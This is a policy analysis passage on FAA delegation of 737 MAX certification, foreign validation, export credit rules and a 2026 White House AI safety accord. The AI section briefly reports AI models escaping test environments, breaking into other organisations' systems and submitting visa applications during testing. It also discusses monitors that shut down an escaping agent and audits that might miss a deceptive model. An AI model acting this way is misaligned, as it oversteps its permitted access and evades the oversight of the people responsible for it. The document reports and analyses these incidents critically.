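The FAA did not know enough about MCAS to object, but in other cases its specialists did object and their managers overruled them. One dispute concerned the cable that controls the MAX's rudder, which fragments might cut if an engine broke apart. FAA rules require manufacturers to minimize such dangers. At least six specialists refused to accept the agency's proposed way of showing that the design complied. An expert panel and a review board sided with them, but the responsible manager closed the matter, saying that the agency had followed its rules and procedures. The House committee's staff counted 18 FAA officials,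 including 13 technical experts, whose advice management had rejected.

Another dispute concerned lightning protection on the 787. Boeing stopped putting copper foil on part of the wing and built about 40 sets of wings without it before the FAA had approved the change. On February 22, 2019, the FAA office overseeing Boeing rejected the change because a lightning strike might ignite the fuel. Boeing appealed, and FAA management reversed the decision a week later.

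Ali Bahrami, then the FAA's safety chief, said manufacturers could build whatever they wanted at their own financial risk, as long as they got approval before delivering it. An FAA official told the committee's staff that this let Boeing pressure managers, since refusing approval would mean scrapping wings worth millions of dollars.

A third case involved the 787's lithium batteries. According to Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, one of his colleagues had proposed enclosing them in steel. Managers left the decision to Boeing's designees, who approved the batteries without an enclosure. After batteries on two aircraft caught fire or smoked in January 2013, the FAA grounded the 787 and then required a steel container, as Collins's colleague had proposed.

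None of these decisions caused the MAX crashes. Managers are entitled to overrule their staff, and engineers can disagree in good faith. But in the rudder case, managers rejected the advice of two review groups, and the House committee's staff did not think the managers had answered it persuasively.

### Pressure on the people doing the checking

Boeing surveyed its own designees in 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification. Of those who replied, 39 percent perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The results are public because a whistleblower gave them to the House committee. Two former heads of the MAX program told committee staff that they knew of the survey but dismissed the idea that undue pressure was a significant problem.

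MITRE surveyed the FAA's safety staff from October 2019 to February 2020. Forty-nine percent of respondents thought nobody would act on their safety concerns, and one employee compared meetings with Boeing to bringing "Nerf weapons" to a knife fight. In the branch that certifies aircraft, 56 percent said outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions, and 54 percent said the agency did not delegate appropriately.

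Only a quarter of the FAA's 7,147 safety employees responded, and they may have been unhappier than the rest. The MAX crashes were also recent, so hindsight may have affected the answers. Still, 69 percent of respondents were comfortable reporting safety problems and 71 percent thought their immediate manager supported safety, so the complaints seem to have been mainly about senior leaders. The Boeing survey took place before the crashes, so hindsight can't explain its results.

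### The case for keeping delegation

The Transportation Department's own review was much more favorable to the system. In April 2019, Secretary Elaine Chao set up an independent committee, the Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process. In its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), the committee judged certification effective, defended delegation, and warned against dismantling it.

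The committee said that the FAA and Boeing had agreed on 93 certification plans for the MAX, and that the FAA had at first delegated 35 and kept 58. These counts differ from the House committee's because the two sets measure different things. Over five years, the FAA delegated more of the plans as it became more confident in the design and in Boeing's ability to manage the work. This is a sensible way to use scarce staff if the regulator has good reasons for its confidence, but the FAA did not have them for MCAS.

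Experts also consistently told the committee that the MAX would not have been safer if Boeing had applied for a new certificate rather than an amended one. A new application would have made the FAA re-examine many old parts, but MCAS was already part of the review because it was new. The committee did want regulators to look harder at how changes affect the rest of an aircraft and how they add up over time.

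The committee defended the system by citing a fall in US airline deaths from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. That is a strong argument against dismantling the system, but it is weak evidence that delegation itself improved safety, because the effect of delegation is as hard to separate from other improvements as CAST's was. The figures also exclude the MAX crashes because both airlines were foreign.

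The committee described its approach as "collaborative, not investigatory," and did not try to assign blame. That may have encouraged people to speak freely, but it was a poor way to find out whether anyone had hidden something. The House committee's staff obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Even so, they recommended better training, closer oversight and direct lines to the FAA for designees, rather than an end to delegation.

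### Capture, lack of expertise or concealment

Concealment best explains what went wrong with MCAS. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reports that the international review found Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators about the system. FAA engineers never saw one simulator result, so they could not question it. But some FAA test pilots knew about the redesign and did not tell their colleagues, so Boeing was not the only source of the problem.

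The FAA's lack of expertise made the gaps harder to notice. The Joint Authorities Technical Review said the agency's engineers might not have had the insight to judge the MAX because they had been so little involved. Delegating work can therefore weaken the knowledge a regulator needs to supervise that work. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

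The evidence of capture comes mainly from other decisions. In the rudder and lightning disputes, managers had their specialists' warnings, so ignorance doesn't explain their decisions well. The lightning case comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test, because Boeing acted deliberately and the agency moved toward Boeing's position within a week. Fully meeting the test would also require showing that the original decision served the public better, which is partly an engineering question.

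The House committee's Democratic staff called the MAX a result of "regulatory capture." Senate Commerce Committee staff under Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman, found similar problems. They concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Those tests took place after the crashes, while the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. They also said that FAA leaders might have obstructed the inspector general's review.

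The evidence therefore supports all three explanations, but for different decisions. Any capture of the FAA was probably weak in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because flying remained very safe and the agency sometimes refused what Boeing wanted.

### What Boeing paid

The FAA had previously caught Boeing's designees acting in the company's interest. In 2015, Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle 13 enforcement cases and investigations, and up to $24 million more if it broke the agreement. It also promised that the two leaders of its ODA unit would not advocate for the company. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that Boeing had missed some of its obligations and that the FAA had not imposed the extra penalties. The initial payment was about 0.015 percent of Boeing's gross profit from 2010 to 2015, which was more than $80 billion.

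The crashes and the grounding cost Boeing far more, over $20 billion according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021). In January 2021 Boeing also agreed to pay over $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA.

Boeing therefore had an enormous financial interest in preventing the crashes, much as chip makers had in preventing fires. That interest can protect the public only if a company recognizes the danger. Managers working to a schedule could see the cost of delay every day, while a crash seemed unlikely.

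### The FAA's former duty to promote aviation

The FAA once had a legal reason to care about the industry's success, because the Federal Aviation Act of 1958 required it to promote civil aviation as well as regulate safety. Critics called this combination the dual mandate. The agency that oversaw offshore drilling had a similar one before the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. Critics argued that the FAA had been too protective of the fast-growing airline. That October, Congress removed "promoting" aviation from the agency's goals and made safety and security its highest priorities. The law still tells the FAA to encourage the development of civil aviation, so Congress did not fully separate promotion from safety.

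The MAX's certification began more than a decade later. Many employees in the MITRE survey still thought senior leaders were "overly concerned with achieving the business-oriented outcomes" of industry. Nobody can know how the FAA would have behaved under the old wording, but changing its stated purpose did not remove the pressure. Boeing could still appeal to managers, and Congress still wanted faster certification. A 2012 law required the FAA to work with industry to improve the process, which it did partly by expanding delegation.

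### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on December 27, 2020. Several provisions correspond closely to failures in the MAX case:

- The FAA must approve each designee itself, and it must assign safety advisers who can supervise and talk to designees directly.
- It may not delegate work on safety-critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how people will react.
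- It must review whether it has enough engineers and technical experts.
- Manufacturers must adopt formal systems for managing safety risks.
- Employees of manufacturers and their suppliers gain federal whistleblower protection.

The second provision would have been especially useful for MCAS, because it would have required the FAA to examine the four-second assumption. The FAA would still have needed Boeing to disclose the 10-second test, or would have needed the skill to run a similar one.

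The FAA was slow to carry out the law. The 2021 Senate report found that the agency had missed a September deadline for the staffing review and still had only 25 engineers and technical project managers to oversee about 1,500 Boeing designees. The office was also investigating new cases of undue pressure. That February, Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that the inspector general wanted changes beyond those the agency had already made.

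### The door plug and the expert panel

On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug flew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in midair. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had left out the bolts that hold the panel in place.

This was a manufacturing error, so it is weak evidence about who should approve designs. But the FAA had taken over issuing the final certificates for all new MAX aircraft in 2019, so its own inspectors had cleared this one. A government inspector at the end of the production line may miss a mistake that workers have already covered with a cabin wall.

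The following month, an expert panel that Congress had created in the 2020 law published its review of Boeing's ODA unit. Panel member Javier de Luis, an aerospace engineer whose sister died in the Ethiopian crash, told a hearing that the panel had read more than 4,000 pages of documents and interviewed 250 Boeing employees at six sites (Senate Commerce Committee, *FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report*, 2025).

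The panel said the documents Boeing submitted "did not provide objective evidence of a foundational commitment to safety" that matched the company's claims. It also found that Boeing had reorganized its ODA unit, leaving managers fewer opportunities to retaliate against designees. But interference still occurred more than three years after the reform law.

The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing, seven to the FAA and two to both. In its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA agreed with all of them and promised to track each one. The panel had proposed giving Boeing six months to produce a plan, but the FAA allowed 90 days. The agency also limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month after the door-plug accident. The limit gave Boeing a much stronger reason to improve than the 2015 fine, because every aircraft it could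 not build delayed revenue.

### What the FAA has returned to Boeing

Boeing kept its authorization to run an ODA unit after the crashes, but the FAA stopped letting the company issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and, when it found production problems, for the 787 in 2022. The FAA renewed Boeing's ODA authorization for three years from June 2025, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Gets Limited Delegation for 737 MAX and 787 Airworthiness Certificates*.

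Boeing regained the authority to issue airworthiness certificates in stages. From September 29, 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternating weeks for some MAX and 787 aircraft (FAA 2025). On July 17, 2026, the agency said Boeing could resume issuing them for all new aircraft of both types. FAA (2026) cited eight months of data showing consistent production quality. By that summer the agency had also raised the MAX production limit to 47 a month.

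The FAA and Boeing inspected aircraft in alternating weeks, and their findings were similar (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). Boeing knew that the agency was comparing the results, so its designees may have been unusually careful. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, argued that allowing Boeing to resume self-certification would let government inspectors look for defects earlier in production. The door-plug accident supports his argument, since the final check had not caught the missing bolts.

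The test covered only whether finished aircraft were fit for delivery. Airways notes that the July decision did not involve Boeing certifying the MAX or 787 designs again. MCAS was part of the design the FAA had approved, so even perfect inspections of finished aircraft would not have stopped MCAS from entering service.

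## How countries that import aircraft check the exporter's approval

FAA approval let US airlines fly the 737 MAX, but foreign regulators had to approve it for their own airlines. Their reviews were a second chance to catch the problem with MCAS, but EASA, the European regulator, missed it too. After the second crash, China and Europe grounded the MAX before the FAA did, and each set its own terms for letting it fly again.

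### Minimum standards and validation

The Chicago Convention of 1944 obliges countries to recognize each other's airworthiness certificates if the rules behind them meet international minimum standards. A US-registered airliner can therefore land in Paris without a European review of its design. But a European airline that wants to register the same model at home needs EASA to approve the design. Validation is a compromise between repeating all of the FAA's work, which would be very expensive, and trusting it entirely. The importing authority reviews part of the exporting authority's work and relies on the rest.

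Bilateral safety agreements determine how large that part is. The current US-EU procedures took effect in November 2023, and the two sides amended them in June 2025, according to the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement*. The 2023 text, EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*, explains what happens when an American company seeks European approval.

The FAA first classifies the application. If it is "basic," EASA issues its approval within 15 or 20 working days without a technical review. An application is "non-basic" if, for example, the design uses new technology, needs a new exemption or involves a subject on EASA's public list of safety concerns. For non-basic applications, EASA writes a work plan listing what it will examine, and the FAA checks everything else against the European rules. EASA staff who want to read a test report must justify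 the request and get a manager's approval. EASA must process the application as classified even if it disagrees with the FAA's classification, but it can raise the disagreement in a later audit.

EASA also recognizes the FAA's system of designees. When it accepts an FAA finding about a Boeing aircraft, it may therefore be accepting the judgment of a Boeing employee.

### The MAX in Europe

Boeing applied to the FAA and EASA for approval of the first MAX model on June 28, 2012, under an earlier version of the same procedures. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) says the agency's team concentrated on the new features that others had pointed out, such as the engines, electronically controlled wing spoilers and cockpit displays. The team also looked at cybersecurity, wiring and how pilots would handle false airspeed readings. Both authorities approved the aircraft in March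 2017.

MCAS was "not adequately highlighted" to EASA as either new or critical, so the agency had little reason to put it in the work plan. A second check adds most when it doesn't depend on the first. If an exporter misses a dangerous flaw in one design out of ten, and an importer starting from scratch would miss half of those flaws, one design in twenty is approved with a dangerous flaw. But if the importer reviews only what the exporter highlights, it will probably miss the same flaws, and the figure stays close to one in ten.

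Poor information explains only part of what EASA missed. EASA's later review found that the procedure for unreliable airspeed gave pilots too much to do and that some flight-control wiring broke the rules on physical separation, even though EASA had looked at both subjects during the original validation.

### Why exporters want a trusted regulator

Boeing benefits when foreign regulators trust the FAA, because it can do most of the work of showing compliance just once and deliver to many countries at about the same time. If that trust disappears, each regulator can ask for its own tests and delay deliveries. Exporters therefore have a commercial reason to want a strict regulator at home, or at least one with a strict reputation. That reputation can last for years after the regulator's checks have weakened, as it did with the 737 MAX.

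Trust also led importers to check less. In 2015 US and European officials set a goal of cutting the time and cost of validation to 20 percent of the 2011 level by 2022, according to a roadmap from EASA (2018). They planned eventually to approve even each other's large airliners without technical involvement. The roadmap cited growing demands on the authorities' staff as more countries entered the aircraft business. Aviation Today (2017) reported that manufacturers had also been working with both regulators to avoid repeating tests. Officials signed the latest version of the roadmap on August 24, 2018, about two months before the Lion Air crash.

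### Three days in March 2019

Foreign regulators at first followed the FAA's lead. On November 7, 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered changes to the Boeing 737 MAX's flight manual, and EASA adopted the order the same day. After the Ethiopian Airlines crash on March 10, 2019, foreign regulators acted without waiting for the FAA.

On March 11, the FAA told other authorities that it was reviewing planned changes to MCAS and pilot training but let the MAX keep flying. The same day, China ordered its airlines to stop flying the aircraft. On March 12, EASA suspended all MAX flights in Europe, including those of foreign airlines, because evidence suggested that the two crashes had similar causes. Canada and the United States followed on March 13.

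China and Europe could act quickly because grounding an aircraft takes much less evidence than finding the fault in its design. They also had less to lose if they were wrong. The FAA would be grounding its own country's best-selling airliner, while Europe is home to Airbus and China was developing a competing aircraft. Their rivalry with Boeing made it easier to act on their safety concerns, though those concerns may still have been sincere.

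### Separate terms for the return

Each authority also decided for itself when the MAX could return to service. Boeing's *Changes to the 737 MAX / Validation* states that FAA decisions apply only to airlines under the FAA's jurisdiction.

| Authority | Stopped flights | Allowed them again | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | March 13, 2019 | November 2020 | The FAA's review of Boeing's changes |
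| European Union | March 12, 2019 | January 2021 | EASA's own design review |
| Singapore | March 12, 2019 | September 2021 | Changes approved by the FAA and others, and nine months of flight data |
| China | March 11, 2019 | Design changes set in December 2021; first passenger flight by a Chinese airline in January 2023 | Design changes, pilot training and accident findings |

EASA set four conditions for clearing the 737 MAX to fly again, according to AirlineRatings' *European safety agency gives green light to 737 MAX*. Investigators had to understand the two accidents sufficiently, EASA had to approve and mandate Boeing's design changes, it had to finish an independent review of the wider design, and pilots had to have adequate training. About 20 EASA experts worked on this for around 20 months, according to EASA (2020).

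EASA's pilots tried several failures in Boeing's engineering simulator, and some results differed from those in Boeing's documents. The agency found no further unsafe condition in those tests, but it concluded that the weaknesses behind MCAS were "not an isolated case." It also added its own restrictions, such as barring the MAX from certain high-precision approaches. Boeing had not suitably tested how a sensor failure would affect those approaches, and the results of EASA's own simulator tests did not fully satisfy the agency.

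Boeing also agreed to make the data from the angle sensors more reliable, first on a later model, the 737-10, and then on MAX aircraft already in service. EASA considered the MAX safe without this improvement. It tied the work to the 737-10 so that it could let the existing aircraft fly and still withhold approval of the later model if Boeing did not make the improvement.

China's terms are harder to interpret. Yicai Global's *China Issues Boeing 737 Max With Airworthiness Directive* reports three preconditions: design changes, full pilot retraining, and clear conclusions from the accident investigations with effective remedies. The design changes included Boeing's new software, rerouted wiring and revised manuals, according to ch-aviation. EASA had required much the same, so the technical demands barely explain why Chinese airlines waited two years longer.

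AirInsight, an aviation analysis site, says China officially wanted to confirm for itself that the Boeing 737 MAX was safe, but that the aircraft had unofficially become part of the trade dispute with Washington. A timeline from FX Empire shows that in 2022, before the MAX returned to service in China, the country's three largest airlines agreed to buy nearly 300 Airbus jets and its regulator certified the C919, a domestic rival to the MAX. China's pandemic restrictions had also reduced flying, so politics may not account for the whole delay. Caixin's *China Flies First Boeing 737 Max Passenger Flight Since 2019* (2023) describes China as Boeing's most important foreign market, and a buyer that large can make a manufacturer wait for reasons unrelated to safety.

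### Validation since the crashes

The written procedures changed less than one might expect. The 2023 text still aims to reduce the importing authority's involvement and shorten its list of safety concerns. But applications for entirely new airliners remain "non-basic," so the plan to approve them without the authority's technical involvement has not gone ahead. In December 2025, EASA (2025) added to its list for large American aircraft an item on system safety requirements, the area where Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS had failed.

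EASA may have become stricter in practice. Sassofia (2026), an aviation training company, says the agency now examines flight controls, avionics and human factors much more closely on new Boeing aircraft such as the 777X. That is plausible after the 737 MAX crashes, but the company's blog is weak evidence.

The FAA certified the 737-10 on October 20, 2026, and the certification also triggered new safety requirements across the MAX fleet (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). Boeing still needed European and Canadian approval, which it hoped to get within "months" (Ostrower, *Boeing aiming for Canadian and European certification for 737-10 in “months”*). EASA had also approved the 737-9 eight months after the FAA in 2018, before either MAX crash, so the gap for the 737-10 does not prove that EASA has become tougher.

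### A limit on easy credit

Governments also help their aircraft makers through export credit, which means lending to foreign airlines or guaranteeing their loans. This can lead governments to compete to offer easier terms. If one gives an airline 15 years to repay, another may offer 18, and taxpayers in both countries take on more risk even though their aircraft makers may not sell more aircraft.

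Since 1986, the main aircraft-exporting governments have limited the export credits they offer for aircraft. The current agreement, the Aircraft Sector Understanding, took effect in 2011 and applies the same terms to every model, according to the Aviation Working Group's *Summary of 2011 Sector Understanding on Export Credits for Civil Aircraft* (2011). It is part of the OECD's *Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits* (2026). The participants include the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada, Brazil and Japan.

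For a new $100 million jet, a government can support at most $85 million of the price, or $80 million if the airline is in the safest credit category. The airline normally must repay within 12 years, and the government must charge at least a minimum interest rate and a minimum premium for the risk of default. In exceptional cases, the government can allow 15 years if it first notifies the other governments and raises the minimum premium by 35 percent, which would add about $1.8 million to a $5.1 million premium.

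These minimums limit how far participants can undercut each other. The 2011 terms also moved fees closer to market rates, according to Scoop's *Agreement reached on export credits for commercial aircraft*. In 2019, the Aviation Working Group, which represents the industry, submitted a study to the OECD that found continued "market primacy" over export credit. The group favors that outcome and its own expert wrote the study, so the study is not independent proof that the agreement worked.

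The understanding, which the OECD calls a "Gentlemen's Agreement," sets no fines and relies on governments to monitor each other. Each must report the terms of a deal to all the others within a month of its final commitment. A government that suspects a rival of offering overly generous terms can demand an explanation within five working days and then ask for a consultation. The rival must wait for the outcome before going ahead. Governments have a strong reason to use this procedure because their own manufacturers can lose sales when a rival offers an overly generous loan.

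The agreement does not bind outsiders. Its participants invited China and Russia to join in 2011, according to Scoop's *China and Russia invited to new aircraft financing agreement*, but neither was a participant in January 2026. Participants may match an outsider's easier terms after trying to verify them and giving ten days' notice. This protects their manufacturers, but if China offered generous loans for the C919, countries could start competing on loan terms again.

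The agreement covers finance because its purpose is to make exporters compete on price and quality rather than on government credit, and because aviation authorities already handled safety. Finance is also much easier to monitor than safety. A trade official can tell that a 15-year repayment term is longer than a 12-year one, but judging whether a flight-control system is safe takes engineers and test data.

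### What foreign buyers need to enforce a standard

A foreign regulator needs enough expertise to question the exporter's work. EASA could send its own pilots into the simulator and audit Boeing and its software supplier. Countries that only import aircraft rarely have staff who can do this, and they may lack a close working relationship with the FAA. ARSA, a trade association for repair companies, quotes the FAA as saying it makes aircraft approval agreements only with countries that build aircraft for export to the United States.

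Even expert regulators can do little without data. EASA depended on Boeing for its engineering simulator, and when the pandemic limited access, it relied partly on other authorities' tests for one type of failure. After the crash in Ethiopia, the country's investigators asked EASA to help analyze the flight recorders, and a French laboratory read them in Paris. A foreign government buying an AI model would need similar access to test it, but the US export program does not require sellers to provide that access.

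The importing country must also be able to refuse the aircraft. Boeing could not easily ignore Europe or China, but a country with a few aircraft on order has little bargaining power. Refusing them could hurt its own airline more than the manufacturer, especially if the airline has no affordable alternative.

Small countries can partly make up for their limited capacity to review aircraft designs by using other regulators' work. Singapore's regulator assessed design changes that the FAA and other authorities had already approved, and it reviewed nine months of flights by MAX aircraft that had returned to service elsewhere (CAAS, 2021). This costs far less than a full design review, but it works only if a larger authority has done a full review independently.

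## What AI companies have agreed with the White House on safety controls

AI developers don't need a US regulator's approval before they release a model, but in the Accord of September 29, 2026, six companies promised the White House that they would check their own models and hire outside auditors. They have since set dates for starting this work, but they have not agreed on what the auditors should test or what happens to a company that breaks its promise.

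### Who signed and who did not

Five chief executives signed the accord alongside President Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also signed. The White House now lists SpaceX in place of xAI, which SpaceX has acquired. The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

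Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Accord, as Stan notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Both build their own models and sell access to other companies' models. Microsoft also leads one of the export consortia that the Commerce Department designated in November, so a company can get federal help selling AI abroad without signing the Accord. If the Accord makes the public trust AI more, Microsoft and Amazon will benefit without paying for any audits.

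Anthropic, one of the signers, had recently reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI, which also signed, had disclosed similar incidents. Some developers had also called for a slower pace of development.

### Four layers of checking

First, each company promised internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the agreement at length. The agreement covers training and deployment, names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and commits companies to ensuring that models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways." For example, a company might use software that monitors an AI agent during a test and shuts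 it down if it tries to leave the test environment.

Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. Boeing's designees had a similar job, and four of them knew about the test pilot's slow reaction but apparently didn't tell the FAA. The signers promised to "empower" their teams, but they didn't promise to let them stop a release or to protect them from managers who want to go ahead. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored its staff's security concerns months before its models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

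Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended." Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company addresses their findings.

This gives a warning several chances to reach someone with authority. But except for the auditor, everyone in the chain works for the company or sits on its board. Directors who are independent of managers can still depend on a controlling shareholder for their seats. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes that elect the board.

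Only parts of the Accord amount to a safety standard. An outsider could check whether a company has hired an auditor, but not whether its controls are "robust," because the signers did not define the word.

### What "morally binding" means

Under the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding," a company that dismissed its auditor would break no law and owe no fine. It would risk bad publicity and the displeasure of officials who control export licenses and federal contracts, but the signers did not make those licenses or contracts conditional on compliance. Basu, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," and Duball found no announced enforcement mechanism.

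The chip makers' agreement with EPA was just as unenforceable, but it contained a numerical target and required a report every year, while the Accord has no numerical target or reporting requirement.

Trump told reporters that it was "very hard" for an outsider to get into such complex models. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse. Duball notes that he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against companies that deceive consumers. The commission might be best placed to give the Accord some legal force. It could plausibly bring a case against a company that falsely advertised a clean audit, though it could not punish one for failing to hire an auditor.

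State law and private lawsuits already go further than the Accord. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation, including failure to follow the framework. Companies still write the rules, as they do under the Accord, but the state can penalize violations. OpenAI also faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in.

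The signers accepted that turning their commitments into law might eventually make sense. Zuckerberg called the agreement "a start." But Trump still opposes federal legislation, so the companies have little reason to expect the commitments to become binding soon.

The administration has a task force to follow up, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. It adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). Its first "action" followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing (Gold, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, 2026). The task force also told AI companies to report incidents and warned, "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). However, a White House task force cannot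 fine a company unless Congress gives it that power.

### The dates announced in December

The Accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3, 2026, the task force met representatives of all six companies, and the White House published the dates they had agreed on.

| Date | What each company agreed to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and its power to delay a release |
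| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor examines and when the work must end |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the controls must all be working |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | What the minimum is |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | What follows if the committee finds a problem |

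Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor as saying that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement." The deadlines make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, since reporters can ask each company in January whether it has an auditor. The board review is the weakest promise because companies only "will aim" to hold it, according to the White House wording in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

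The dates are also in an awkward order. A company must hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the auditor to check. The board committee should meet by the day those standards are due, but it may have no audit findings to discuss because the auditor has no deadline. The January meeting may therefore show only that a company has the right people and documents in place.

### Six companies, six standards

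"Minimum internal standards" could mean one minimum for all six companies or a minimum that each company sets for itself. The second reading fits the evidence better because the White House named no common document, and the companies have promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which suggests that they don't have them yet. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, also reads the Accord as leaving companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler, *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, 2026).

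Suppose one company's minimum standard requires it to review everything its agents do during a test, while another's requires it to review 1 percent. Both could pass an audit, and a customer who heard only that they had passed would not know their standards differed. The second company would also finish its tests sooner, which would put pressure on the first to relax its standard.

The customer might not learn the audit results. Auditors report to the board committee, and under the four commitments and the December dates, a company doesn't have to show the results to the government, the other signers or the public. The EPA at least received pooled totals from the chip makers. A company can publish its audit, but it is more likely to do so when the result is good.

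### Why the audits may not reveal much

Each company chooses and pays its own auditor. Auditors who want to be hired again have a reason to be agreeable, and a company can look for an agreeable one from the start. Suppose a company's controls have a serious flaw that any competent auditor has an 80 percent chance of noticing. If a public body assigned one auditor at random, the flaw would escape notice 20 percent of the time. But suppose the company first sounds out three auditors and hires one that sees no problem, if there is one. The flaw then comes to light only if all three notice it, so the chance that it escapes is

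1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49.

The figures are invented, and they assume that the auditors work independently and reveal their views before they are hired. But they show that a company could more than double its chance of a clean report without bribing or threatening anyone.

Evaluators who check chip-making equipment against the SEMI S2 safety guideline also depend on fees from the companies they judge. But their reports go to a buyer whose own engineers will work beside the machine, whereas an AI audit goes to directors of the company that made the model.

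The criterion is also weak, because an auditor who assesses whether controls are "operating as intended" has to judge them by what the company intended. If a company designs a monitor to flag suspicious behavior for review within 30 days, and the reviews happen on day 29, the monitor is working as intended, but it is nearly useless against a model that can break into another company's computers in an afternoon. A stronger audit would also assess whether the controls are good enough to prevent serious harm, which requires a standard that the company did not write.

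The signers also did not specify what the auditor may see. An auditor that reads policies and interviews managers can learn whether a monitoring team exists, but it would need to test the model, see the raw logs and talk to engineers privately to learn whether the team would catch a deceptive model. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) has questioned whether Anthropic's approach to admitting independent evaluators will create meaningful oversight.

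### What the auditors want, and what they would gain

Some of the most specific criticism has come from people who sell audits. Avani Desai, chief executive of Schellman, a company that assesses cybersecurity and AI systems, writes in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the Accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then audit them. It could also accept a narrow assignment that leaves out the greatest risks, and customers might mistake its favorable report for approval of the whole system.

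Desai wants auditors to meet minimum qualifications, publish their methods, disclose conflicts of interest and have their work independently reviewed. Reports would have to state what the auditor left out. She also warns that audits could become too expensive for smaller developers.

In the Federal News Network commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN also calls for rules for auditors. He acknowledges a business motive, saying a credible market protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them.

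Desai's article discloses that Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so qualification rules could bring it customers and keep out cheaper rivals, a pattern that fits Stigler's theory of regulation. But the article's main criticism is correct, as anyone can check against the text of the Accord. Schellman's commercial interest is a better reason for caution about the proposed solution, especially about who would decide which auditors qualify.

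Researchers who test AI models want stricter terms. On September 18, eleven days before the signing, more than 100 people signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). "Embedding" means placing outside evaluators inside a company so that they can study its models and practices closely. The letter welcomed calls for this from several industry leaders, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and set out conditions:

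- AI companies must not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it or tie its pay to its findings.
- Each company should admit several evaluators with different expertise and let them disclose their disagreements.
- Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the board and publish their findings, after a limited time for removing sensitive information.
- They need protection from retaliatory lawsuits and confidence that their funding will survive an unflattering report.
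- Their access should match that of the company's highly privileged employees, except for customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data.

These terms would fix several weaknesses in the Accord. The Forum has put similar terms into a standard called AEF-1, which a few evaluators have begun to use. But many of the signers run or work for evaluation organizations, which would gain work and influence if companies accepted the terms. Others, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, have less to gain.

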